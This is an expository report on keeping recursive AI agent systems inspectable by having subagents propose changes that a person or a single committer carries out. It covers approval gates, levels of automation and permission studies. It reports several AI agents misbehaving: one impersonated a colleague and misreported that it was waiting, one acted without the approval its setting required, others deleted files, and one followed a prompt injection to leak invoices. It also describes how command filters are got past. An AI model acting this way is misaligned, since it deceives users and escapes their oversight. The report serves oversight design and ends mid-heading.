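# Recursive AI agents that propose rather than decide: designs for keeping them inspectable

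## What recursive agents are, and what it means to propose rather than decide

A recursive agent system is software in which a language model splits a task into parts, gives each part to another model instance, and combines their answers. Those instances may split their own parts further. Developers build systems this way because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a large job, such as changing code across a whole firm, far exceeds that limit. Some commercial products already use this pattern. *Spine* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can start child sessions from a parent session, and that Anthropic's Claude Code can start further agents through scripted workflows.

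When dozens of agents work on one job, the person who asked for it does not see most of their choices. Many are harmless, but a few lead to deleted data or a service going offline. A designer can let each agent act on its own judgement, or have the agents describe the changes they would make and leave the decision to someone or something else.

### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model produces only text, so it affects the world through tool calls. The model writes a function's name and parameters in an agreed format, the software around the model runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, points out that this surrounding software holds the credentials and the functions' code. In a narrow sense, then, a model only proposes. Whoever built the software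 decides whether a proposed call must pass any check before it runs.

In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It chooses a step, reads the result, uses it to choose the next step, and continues until it judges the task complete. Weber found that some authors call any component that answers a prompt an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over the flow of work. She adopts the minimal definition. The definition here includes the loop because only a system that chooses its own next step can choose to start another agent.

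*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that builds its context, calls tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. The context is the text the model is given at each step (its instructions, the task, and the results so far). The harness also sets permissions, so two agents that run on the same model can differ completely in what they can change.

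An agent can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task, usually with a separate context. When subagents start subagents, the result is a task tree. The first agent is the root, and the depth of the tree is the number of levels below it.

### One run, from the root down and back

Suppose a firm's product is made up of 40 separate programs, called services, that all use an outdated software library. An engineer asks an agent to remove the library everywhere. This root agent reads the list of services, groups them by the team responsible, and starts 8 team-level agents. Each of these starts 5 service-level agents, one per service. That makes 1 + 8 + 40 = 49 agents in a tree of depth 2. Each service-level agent then takes 30 actions that could need approval, such as changing a configuration or deploying a new version, for a total of 1,200. The numbers are invented, and real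 jobs will be less regular.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a simple model of what passes between the levels of a recursive agent. It reduces recursion to two operations, call and return. A call pauses the parent and opens a new context that holds only the subtask. The child works in that context and may make calls of its own. A return deletes the child's context and appends the child's final answer to the parent's context, without the reasoning that led to it. In the basic version, the parent does not keep the wording of the subtask either, but the paper offers a variant that preserves it.

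This model runs one child at a time, but a full harness can run many. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the parent writes a short program that starts its subagents in parallel. Each subagent gets its own tools and an isolated workspace, with no access to the parent's context or to its siblings. When it finishes, it writes a structured record to a file, and the parent's program merges the records. The parent sees only the merged output, not the subagents' reasoning, tool calls or file changes. Every subagent can start further subagents, down to a default limit of 3 levels.

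A depth limit is one way to stop a tree of agents from growing without end. *LCM* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' contexts, instead requires a subagent to state which part of its work it is handing over and which part it is keeping before it can start another agent. Each delegated task must therefore be smaller than the one it came from.

In the library task, each service-level agent returns a report on its service. Each team-level agent condenses five of these reports into one, and the root condenses the eight team reports into an answer for the engineer. The root's context then contains eight short reports, and its only information about the 1,200 actions is what agents one or two levels down happened to include in their summaries.

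### Proposal, decision, commit

Most of what an agent does can be discarded. When a service-level agent edits a private copy of the code, it changes nothing that anyone else relies on. A side effect is a change outside the agent's own workspace, such as a sent message, a payment, a deleted record, or a new version released to customers.

A few side effects can determine how a run turns out. Wang and colleagues give the example of a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code and then start a server. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions but only two side effects, the renamed account and the misdirected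 message. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have undone either of them.

A proposal is a structured description of a change that has not been made, with the information a reviewer needs to judge it. In the simulated company, "rename the administrator's account to Alex Turner" would have been a proposal, which any colleague would have rejected at a glance. A decision settles whether a change goes ahead and in what form. To commit is to carry out an approved proposal, so that its side effects happen. An agent that acts on its own judgement combines all three steps in a single tool call. A system in which agents propose separates them, so that someone can review a change before it is made.

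A system is inspectable when a person can find out what each agent did or proposed, and on what grounds, in time to change it. A complete log is not enough if nobody can read it until after the deployment. Nor is a request for approval that arrives in time but gives no grounds.

### The steps between suggesting and acting

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, worked on this problem long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with varying amounts of the work left to a computer. Their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard one. The wording in the table follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard. Level 1 is the lowest,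 and the right-hand column applies each level to the library task.

| Level | What the system does | In the library task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Engineers find and remove the library by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every possible replacement |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | It lists the three replacements that pass the tests |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | It writes out one change, and an engineer makes it |
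| 5 | Executes an action upon approval | It makes the change once an engineer agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then executes | It makes the change at noon unless an engineer objects |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | It makes the change and posts a notice |
| 8 | Informs the user only upon request | It makes the change and explains it to anyone who asks |
| 9 | Informs the user only if the system decides it is necessary | It makes the change and reports what it classes as notable |
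| 10 | Acts autonomously | It makes the change, and no person has a part in it |

The line between proposing and deciding falls between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system does nothing until the engineer approves, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead if the engineer doesn't respond. A subagent that can only return proposals works at level 4 because it can't carry them out. Combined with a component that commits what a reviewer approves, it forms a level 5 system.

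For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred alternative, which is level 4. It allows high levels where uncertainty and risk are small. Commercial AI products have been moving toward higher levels. In Weber's comparison of 22 systems, products sold as copilots typically have the user confirm each step, while coding agents show the user only the final result, which puts them at level 7 or above. She classified the systems by herself and largely from vendors' own descriptions, so her survey is better evidence of how these products are designed than of how customers run them.

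*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and executing it. A system can rank high on the automation scale at one stage and low at another, so a single number does not fully describe it. An agent that returns proposals usually ranks high at the first three stages and low at the last. It searches the code, interprets what it finds and picks a replacement without supervision, but stops before executing the change.

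### Why recursion makes the distinction harder

The ten levels assume one user and one system. In a task tree, every agent between the root and the leaves is a system to the agent above it and a user to the agents below. Suppose each service-level agent sends its change to the team-level agent and waits for approval. The arrangement between those two agents is level 5, but the engineer, who hears about the changes when the root reports at the end, is at level 7. "The agents only propose" can therefore be true of every link in the tree while no person decides anything, so the phrase means little unless it is clear who they propose to.

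A second difficulty remains even when a person approves the final change. Suppose the agent for the invoicing service searches the code for the library, finds no mention of it, and returns "library not in use". The service actually loads the library at run time, through a configuration file that the search did not cover. The team-level agent receives five reports and passes up "all five services ready". The root agent receives eight such messages and proposes deleting the library from the firm's internal package store. An engineer reads a clear, well-formed proposal and approves it, and invoicing stops. A person reviewed the proposal before anything was deleted, as intended, but the outcome depended on where an agent two levels below the root had chosen to search. Nobody was asked to approve that choice, because a search has no side effects.

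*From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors spread among cooperating agents, defines an agent as having adopted a falsehood when its output relies on the falsehood as a "functional premise", which is a stronger condition than repeating it. The root in the example never mentions the invoicing service, but it has adopted the error because its proposal makes sense only if the error is true. Return, as Yang and colleagues define it, makes adoption likely because the parent gets an answer with nothing attached that could cast doubt on it.

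Failed runs follow much the same course. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems in full and record where the earliest error behind each failure arose. The median error arose 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged some deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

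The sample contains only failures, so these figures cannot show how often such errors happen. Most of the runs come from older systems in which one manager directs a handful of workers, a much shallower arrangement than 49 agents on three levels. A language model annotated the runs. People had also labeled 88 of them, and in 37 of those the model placed the error's origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. Nobody in the study measured whether deeper trees make things worse, but it seems fair to infer that they do from how return works, since each level discards the text in which a contradiction would show up.

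Withholding the power to act from subagents therefore solves only part of the problem, and designers disagree about who or what should decide. Some think a person should approve every action before it takes effect, which in the library task means up to 1,200 requests. Others think subagents should send proposals to a reviewer, and the only component that holds the credentials should carry out those that pass. Still others think an automated reviewer (a model or program that approves or blocks actions in a person's place) should handle routine actions and leave the exceptions to people.

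## The case for a person approving each action

When a person approves each action, any tool call that could cause a side effect waits for a decision, however deep in the task tree it arises. The agent for the invoicing service can prepare a new version of the service but cannot deploy it until an engineer has seen and approved the request. Each of these actions stays at level 5 of the automation scale.

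The agent waits at a gate, a point in the software where work cannot continue without a person's decision. The gate comes directly before the side effect, so a refusal leaves nothing to repair. This matters because the damage is often permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The approval request also shows the exact action, including the tool and the values the agent will pass to it, whereas a summary might omit an important detail.

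Software enforces the pause for approval, so it doesn't depend on the model following a written instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of the context during a long session. Requiring approval also makes a named person accountable for the decision.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that two problems will remain as models improve. The first is missing information. The instruction "Fix this bug" doesn't specify whether an agent may restart a live server, and no model can recover a preference that the user never expressed. A second model that checks the first lacks this information too. The second problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that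 the agent reads. The checking model may read the same document and be misled in the same way.

The argument works only if the person who gets the request has the information the agent lacks. An engineer who has never worked on the invoicing system may know no more than the agent about how that system loads its libraries.

Wang, Li and Tian also cite industry practice. Of the 21 production systems they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions during a run, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This evidence is weaker, since companies may include approval prompts because they are easy to build. Practice was also changing. In May and June, Michael and Roesner found that both Claude and Codex could have a language model approve actions (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

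### How a run pauses and resumes

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide documents the mechanism in the company's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents. It works as follows:

1. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under a condition that code checks at each call. A deployment tool might need approval only for live systems.
2. An agent calls the tool. Just before execution, the SDK checks the marking and looks for a stored decision. If approval is required and it finds no decision, it records a request and does not run the tool.
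3. At the end of that turn, the run pauses and returns a list of all pending requests, together with the state of the run.
4. The application shows the requests to a person, who approves or rejects each one. A rejection can include a message to the model, such as "deploy to the test system first".
5. The application passes the updated state back to the SDK, and the same run continues from where it stopped.

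The person doesn't have to answer every request at once. Approved calls can go ahead while the others stay pending, and the run then pauses again for those. The application can also save a paused run and resume it later, so the engineer doesn't have to be at her desk when a request arrives.

OpenAI's sample program shows the reviewer the agent's name, the tool's name and the call's arguments. A developer who wants reviewers to also see why the agent made the call, or what led up to it, has to build that display separately.

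A reviewer can also approve or reject a tool for the rest of the run. This choice covers every later call to the tool, whatever the arguments, so an engineer who picks "always approve" after checking one harmless deployment has also approved later deployments that she hasn't seen.

### Requests from nested agents

The SDK lets a developer offer one agent to another as a tool. When the outer agent calls that tool, it starts a nested run, in which the nested agent may call tools that need approval. These approval requests appear on the outermost run, in the same list as the root agent's own requests, rather than going to the agent that started the nested run. The person approves or rejects them there, and the application resumes the root run, which passes the decision to the nested agent.

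In the library task, suppose the agent for the invoicing service, two levels below the root, calls the deployment tool. Neither its team-level agent nor the root can approve the call, so the engineer has to decide. She receives a request that names the invoicing agent, the tool and the version, and when she approves it, the invoicing agent continues from that call.

A developer can require approval for starting the nested agent and, separately, for the tools that the nested agent uses. Before the nested agent starts, the engineer judges its subtask, such as "remove the library from invoicing". She can stop a badly conceived subtask before any work on it begins, but she cannot yet know which actions it will lead to. Approving the start does not approve those actions, because the nested agent's tools still raise their own requests, and she judges each one. If the developer required both kinds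 of approval in the library task, the engineer would get 48 requests to start agents on top of the 1,200 requests for actions.

The mechanism covers only the tools that a developer has marked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, so it advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. Developers would not normally mark a tool that reads files, so the faulty search of the invoicing code would raise no approval request.

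### Three places for a gate

In *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts software agents, compares three places where a developer can put a gate. The last column of the table applies each gate to the library task.

| Gate | Who adds it | Typical wait | In the library task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol request | Developer of the tool server | Minutes | The deployment server asks for confirmation before it restarts invoicing |
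| Durable workflow | Developer of the application | Months or years | The application holds each release until the service's owner signs off |
| Call inside model-written code | Developer of the agent | Until a set expiry | A script that updates all 40 services stops at each deployment |

The protocol request uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. While handling a call, the server that provides the tool sends a question back through the agent's software. This lets the owner of a dangerous tool add a check even if the agent's developer did not think of one, as long as the software can pass the question to a person.

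A durable workflow is a fixed sequence of steps whose progress survives restarts. Cloudflare's example holds an expense claim for approval for up to seven days. Its sample code shows how to record who approved a claim and when, send a reminder after 4 hours, and alert a manager after 24. If nobody answers within the seven days, the workflow stops with an error and does not pay, which keeps the design at level 5. OpenAI likewise advises that a review that times out in cybersecurity work should block the action. However, the developer of a workflow must know in advance where the consequential step will come, which is harder when agents choose their own steps.

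The third gate suits recursive systems in which a model writes a program to direct the work, as the parent agent does in the harness that Lumer and colleagues describe. To approve the whole program at once, a person would have to work out which calls it will make, and a single loop could produce 40 deployments. In Code Mode, Cloudflare's version of this pattern, the model-written code never receives the credentials, and the surrounding software intercepts each call to an outside service before it runs, so the person approves the calls the program actually makes.

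### What users can control today

Michael and Roesner surveyed permission systems that let individual users set the limits on their agents. Between April and early June 2026, they gathered 30 works by following citations from influential papers. They excluded nine that concerned models without tools, applied one policy to all users, or described no concrete system. Eight of the remaining 21 had passed peer review.

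The designs pursued three aims. Twelve tried to keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Eleven expressed policies formally, in a notation precise enough for a program to check. Twelve enforced policies deterministically, without relying on an AI model's judgement. No design fully achieved all three aims. Of the twelve low-effort designs, five also enforced policies deterministically and two others expressed them formally.

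Two proposals came closest to meeting all three aims. AC4A lets users state permissions in plain language or pick them from a list, but doesn't define the formal system behind those permissions. PRUDENTIA has formal policies and deterministic enforcement, but requires the user to make decisions on every query. Per-action approval involves the same trade-off, because it replaces the AI model's judgement with a person's but takes effort from the user each time. Michael and Roesner think meeting all three aims is technically achievable. Their survey classified designs without attacking them, so it doesn't show which ones would resist an attacker.

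They also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Using test accounts, they gave each agent access to email or a folder where the product allowed it, requested tasks under each available setting, and then revoked the access. Four of the five asked users to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

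An approval setting guarantees a human decision only if the software always enforces it, and researchers found a case where it did not. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. The browser log marked the call as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Creating a draft is a minor action, but the user had chosen a setting under which Claude was supposed to ask first, and had no way to turn the exception off. These products are closed and change quickly, so the behavior may since have changed.

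### Damage that approval did not prevent

Zhong and colleagues give the fullest account of how approval fails in practice. They gathered 290 public reports of file misuse by coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software projects' issue pages. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

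Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, often by switching on a mode that turns off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

The prompts in the second group show commands but not their effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In another, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a command that also checked that the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, and searched the result. It then offered to stop asking about that kind of edit, which would have permitted the same edit in any file.

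A defender of approval can fairly say that the 80 cases show what happens without it, since nobody reviewed those actions. Zhong and colleagues reply that users switch approval off because a session can produce hundreds of prompts. A safeguard that people routinely disable protects them less than intended. Users who leave approval on may still not review each action closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

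Neither study measures how much harm approval prevents. People post about a folder that an agent deleted but not about a deletion they refused, so public reports leave out the cases where approval worked. The developers in the survey described their own habits and were not a representative sample.

### Fewer and clearer requests

Defenders accept that people tire of answering prompts, but they see this as a design problem. Wang, Li and Tian compare it to early browser warnings about insecure websites, which most users ignored. More people heeded the warnings after researchers simplified their wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice the default. For agents, the equivalent remedies are sandboxes, standing rules and clearer previews.

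A sandbox limits an agent's commands to a set of files and connections, so the agent can work inside it without asking. Zhong and colleagues counted approval prompts on 112 simple file tasks. Codex, which asks only when a command must leave its sandbox, needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. The test program chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so a more cautious user would see more prompts. Sandboxes caused problems in 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and users who kept getting requests to leave the sandbox turned it off. Others let an agent delete the project files inside them.

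Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It requires the user's approval beforehand only for actions that it can't reverse, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, Claude Code noticed and undid it in eight. In the other three, Claude Code accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. YoloFS required 0.4 user decisions per task, not counting the final review. YoloFS can't take back a message that an agent has already sent.

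Standing rules settle common cases in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the software first blocks whatever a deny rule covers, then permits whatever an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to a person. The rules should depend on whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do. Many products instead match the text of a command, and Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such filters failed. For example, a rule against the standard delete command does not stop a short Python program from deleting the same file.

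Users' own permission rules have done poorly in a direct test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the 113 participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than either asking a person to approve each action or having a model review each one. That supports deciding case by case, but it does not show that people decide well, since a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

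Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also warn against turning repeated approvals into rules, because the approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, because otherwise an agent that is refused one way of deleting a folder can try another.

Clearer previews help with the prompts that remain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note, copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary prompt cannot reveal the problem, which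 is what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

In one study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, with 20 people using each of four displays. Those who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. The share fell to 43.3% when the display gave the exact arguments, and to 32.5% when it added the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% with a fourth display, which held the same facts as the log but joined them into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". Most of the improvement came from the added information. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Participants took a median of 33 seconds with the fullest display and 16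 with the simplest.

### The library task with a request for every action

Most of the 1,200 requests in the library task would resemble the one for report.csv. For example, the engineer might read a request from the ledger service's agent to change the setting "loader" from 1 to 2. The request doesn't show whether the agent has already installed the new loader or why the setting exists, and the engineer would need to know both to judge whether the change is safe. At 33 seconds each, the 1,200 decisions would take 11 hours.

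The remedies could shorten the list considerably. Suppose that 24 of each agent's 30 actions edit or test a private copy of the code. If a sandbox lets these run without a prompt, 240 requests remain. If a standing rule also permits each service's four deployments to a test system, that leaves 80 requests, covering a change to the live settings and a live release for each service. The root agent's request to delete the library from the package store brings the total to 81. At the same pace, an engineer could review these in about 45 minutes, and each concerns a change that could interrupt a service.

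The last request is the one that stops invoicing. A bare prompt would show only the library's name and the command to delete it. A preview built from the record of the run could also show that the deletion relies on 40 reports, and that the report on invoicing relies on a text search that found nothing. An engineer who knew how invoicing loads its libraries could refuse on that basis, but she would have to notice the empty search result in a chain that runs through two levels of agents. The evidence for previews is weakest in such cases. Hossain and colleagues found that when the harm depended on how several steps were linked, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

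## The case for subtasks returning proposals and one component acting

Under per-action approval, the engineer in the library task gets one chance to prevent the invoicing failure, at the end, when an empty search result two levels down is easy to miss. Advocates of proposals would have that result reported earlier. Each subagent returns a description of what it found and what it would change. A program combines these proposals, a reviewer decides on them together, and a single component, the committer, carries out the approved ones. Subagents can't deploy or delete anything, so they don't have to stop halfway to ask for approval. Some evidence suggests that people reject plans more often than single actions, so seeing the 40 service changes side by side may also help the engineer.

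### Factored cognition and open agencies

The design draws on two older ideas. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction by the non-profit research group Ought, describes the first as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people understand how the task divides and supervise the reasoning steps directly, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results. A person who can't judge a job done by 49 agents can still judge whether one search covered the right files.

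*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) contrasts a single opaque agent that both plans and acts with an "open agency" that separates the two roles. In an open agency, some models generate diverse plans on request, most of which people will discard. Independent critics help compare the plans. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and separate monitors provide the basis for revising it.

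His sequel, *Role Architectures* (2023), states that "choice is a human function", which AI supports by evaluating and explaining the options. It also recommends limiting the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action, so that a model that usually does roughly what people want, but occasionally makes a serious mistake, could still contribute to consequential work. Neither essay reports an experiment. Drexler has kept to the general approach. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) presents Drexler's recent work as a shift of attention from singular AI systems to the institutions that direct them.

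Ought and Drexler differ on what people need to be able to inspect. In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler grants that people may not understand a message even if it is in human language. He is willing to let models exchange messages that people can't read while developing and testing proposals, because a plan must eventually describe concrete actions and evaluators can favor plans with clear explanations. The invoicing failure counts against inspecting only the plan. The proposal to delete the library was readable, but the mistake was in an earlier search. Catching that mistake requires both Drexler's separation of roles and Ought's attention to the steps.

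### Objections to dividing the work

Drexler developed the open agency model from his earlier Comprehensive AI Services model, in which many bounded services together do what others expected of one general agent. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, objected that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. For example, writing his comments required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how that could be divided among several services. He also expected a system whose parts and connections people must understand to be outcompeted by one that learns its own structure. In summary, he argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually or to combine weak ones into a competitive system.

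In *Role Architectures*, Drexler answers that the roles needn't go to weak models. One capable model could design the structure and fill every role, often with only a different prompt for each, and cross-checks would use computing time rather than salaried staff. This addresses the worry about weak services but not the one about tasks that are hard to split. The library task splits well because the 40 services are separate programs, but an essay or the diagnosis of a single puzzling fault may not. Even then, one agent can work on the whole problem and return a proposal, so proposal and action can be separated without dividing the task.

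But if one model fills every role, its critics may share its mistakes. Drexler acknowledges that copies respond identically to identical inputs, and he relies on deliberate diversity among the models to prevent collusion. A copy of the invoicing agent given the same files would probably run the same search and agree with the result. A critic with different information, such as a log of the libraries that each running service loads, is much more likely to find the error.

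Ngo was also concerned about the service that combines the others. It would need to understand the world broadly and manage long plans, so it might become the powerful goal-directed agent that the model was meant to avoid. In a task tree, the parent agent combines the others' work, and it also chooses the subtasks and controls what gets passed up the tree. That is a reason to give it little discretion when it combines its children's proposals. Ngo also expected firms to remove people from the process once they no longer improved the results, and Drexler accepted that this was a danger.

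In the comments on Drexler's essay, one reader thought an open agency would be too slow and expensive to compete. Another replied that automated evaluation could run in real time on perhaps 10 to 20 times the hardware. But this would take people out of the evaluation, so the reply doesn't defend a design in which people choose. A third reader pointed out that well-behaved parts can form a badly behaved whole, as when good people make up a harmful corporation.

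One commenter pointed out that a reviewer who picks one of N proposals conveys at most log₂ N bits about what she wants. Choosing among four billion proposals would convey only about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a single proposal for an advanced task contains kilobytes. The commenter therefore suggested giving feedback over repeated rounds. Approving or rejecting one proposal conveys at most one bit, so a reviewer who rejects a proposal should also give a reason.

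### What a proposal contains

A reviewer needs enough information to judge a change, and the committer needs enough to carry it out without interpreting anything. The nine fields below cover both needs. The right-hand column shows a proposal from the invoicing agent after it has found the configuration file through which the service loads the library. The details are invented, as in the rest of the library task.

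| Field | What it holds | Invoicing example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The thing the change would alter | The live configuration file of the invoicing service |
| Current state | The version the agent read | Version 87, which names the old library |
| Exact change | Edits and commands ready to run | Replace the old library's name with the new one's, then restart the service at 22:00 |
| Reason | How the change serves the task | The firm is retiring the old library |
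| Evidence | Links to results, and whatever the change relies on | Log of loaded libraries; 212 passing tests; relies on the new library being in the package store |
| Alternatives rejected | Other options, and why the agent dropped them | Rewrite the service to need neither library: several weeks' work |
| Uncertainty | What the agent didn't check or couldn't settle | No test covers invoices in foreign currencies |
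| How to undo it | Steps back, and whatever they rely on | Restore version 87 and restart; relies on the old library being in the package store |
| Agent | Who drafted it, and who started that agent | The invoicing agent, started by the finance team's agent |

The harness can fill in several of these fields from its own records, such as which version of the file the agent read, which tests ran, and which agent started which, so a model can't misreport them. The model has to write the reason, the rejected alternatives and the uncertainty. Uncertainty is the least dependable field, because an agent won't mention a configuration file it has overlooked.

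A finding that nothing needs to change should take the same form, with an empty "exact change" field. Otherwise no one would review the invoicing agent's original answer, "library not in use", even though the later deletion depends on it.

### From draft to record

A proposal then goes through seven steps:

1. **Draft.** The subagent works in a private copy of the service and fills in the fields.
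2. **Validate.** A program checks that no field is missing, that the target belongs to the part of the task the agent received, and that the change applies cleanly to the stated version. It also tries out the undo steps in a copy. A proposal that fails goes back to the agent without taking up anyone's time.
3. **Criticize.** A separate agent looks for reasons to refuse, using information the first agent didn't have. It can attach an objection but can't edit the proposal.
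4. **Merge.** A program combines the proposals of all the subagents under one parent.
5. **Review.** A person approves each change, rejects it with a reason, or asks for a different version.
6. **Commit.** The committer confirms that the approval still holds and then makes exactly the approved change. If a command fails, it stops.
7. **Record.** The harness adds the proposal, the objections, the decision, the reviewer's name and the result to the trace. It keeps rejected proposals too, so that a later agent can find out why someone refused a similar change.

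Validation is the step that takes the least effort, and it can catch many routine mistakes, but it doesn't test whether a change is wise. For example, a well-formed proposal to delete the wrong library passes every check in step 2.

### Merging without losing the originals

In Yang and colleagues' model of recursion, a parent receives a child's answer, but the child's reasoning is lost. Merging reverses this loss if every combined entry keeps a link to the proposals it combines. The pseudocode below runs at each level of the tree. "relies_on" lists what a proposal needs, taken from its evidence and undo fields.

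```
function merge(reports, expected_children):
    package.missing   = children that sent no report,
                        plus anything the reports list as missing
    package.conflicts = every conflict the reports already list
    proposals         = every original the reports link to

    for each pair (a, b) in proposals:
        if a.target == b.target and a.exact_change != b.exact_change:
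            add (a.id, b.id) to package.conflicts
        if a.target in b.relies_on or b.target in a.relies_on:
            add (a.id, b.id) to package.conflicts

    for each group of identical proposals outside package.conflicts:
        add {exact_change, sources: ids of the group} to package.changes

    return package      # the originals stay in storage, unedited
```

The parent agent does not resolve conflicts between its subagents. If two subagents propose different values for the same option, the parent passes both proposals to the reviewer. If the parent picked one, it would be making a decision nobody asked it to make, and the reviewer would never learn that the subagents disagreed. The parent can add a comment to the two original proposals, for instance that one value matches the other services.

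The second test in the loop finds conflicts between changes to different things. The root proposes deleting the package store's copy of the old library, but the invoicing proposal relies on that copy for its undo steps. The program therefore reports that the deletion conflicts with the invoicing proposal and with the proposal for every other service that would need the old library to undo its change. No single subagent could have noticed these conflicts, since each saw only its own service.

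The test is crude. It flags pairs of proposals that merely need to happen in a certain order, and it depends on proposals using the same name for the same thing. It also misses anything an agent should have listed but didn't. A computer can easily compare every pair, since 40 service proposals and one deletion make only 820.

The list of missing reports also matters because, if the agent for the payroll service crashes, a summary of the four remaining services can look complete. Before the engineer approves a deletion that would affect payroll, she can see from the list that nobody has checked it.

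### Why only the committer can write

If each subagent has the password to the live systems and an instruction to wait for approval, this design still depends on models obeying the instruction. A subagent with read-only credentials can still write a misleading proposal if it is confused or manipulated, but it can't deploy anything. Cloudflare's Code Mode applies the same principle by keeping credentials away from model-written code.

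Letting only one component act also makes the record complete. Every side effect passes through the committer, so an engineer who wants to know what changed last night can read one list. If 40 agents could write to live systems, she would have to trust that each had logged its own actions.

The committer should be an ordinary program without a language model. Proposals contain text that agents copied from documents, and that text could carry a prompt injection to any model that reads it. A program that runs the commands in the "exact change" field is not vulnerable to prompt injection, although it will run a harmful command if a reviewer approves one.

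Concentrating the credentials creates a risk, because whoever takes over the committer controls everything it can reach. A firm can limit this by running a separate committer for each system and issuing each one a credential that covers a single approved change and expires within minutes. Even a "read-only" agent can send a secret out of the firm if it can fetch any web page, because it can put the secret in the page's address. The harness therefore has to treat requests to outside sites as side effects.

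### When an approval lapses

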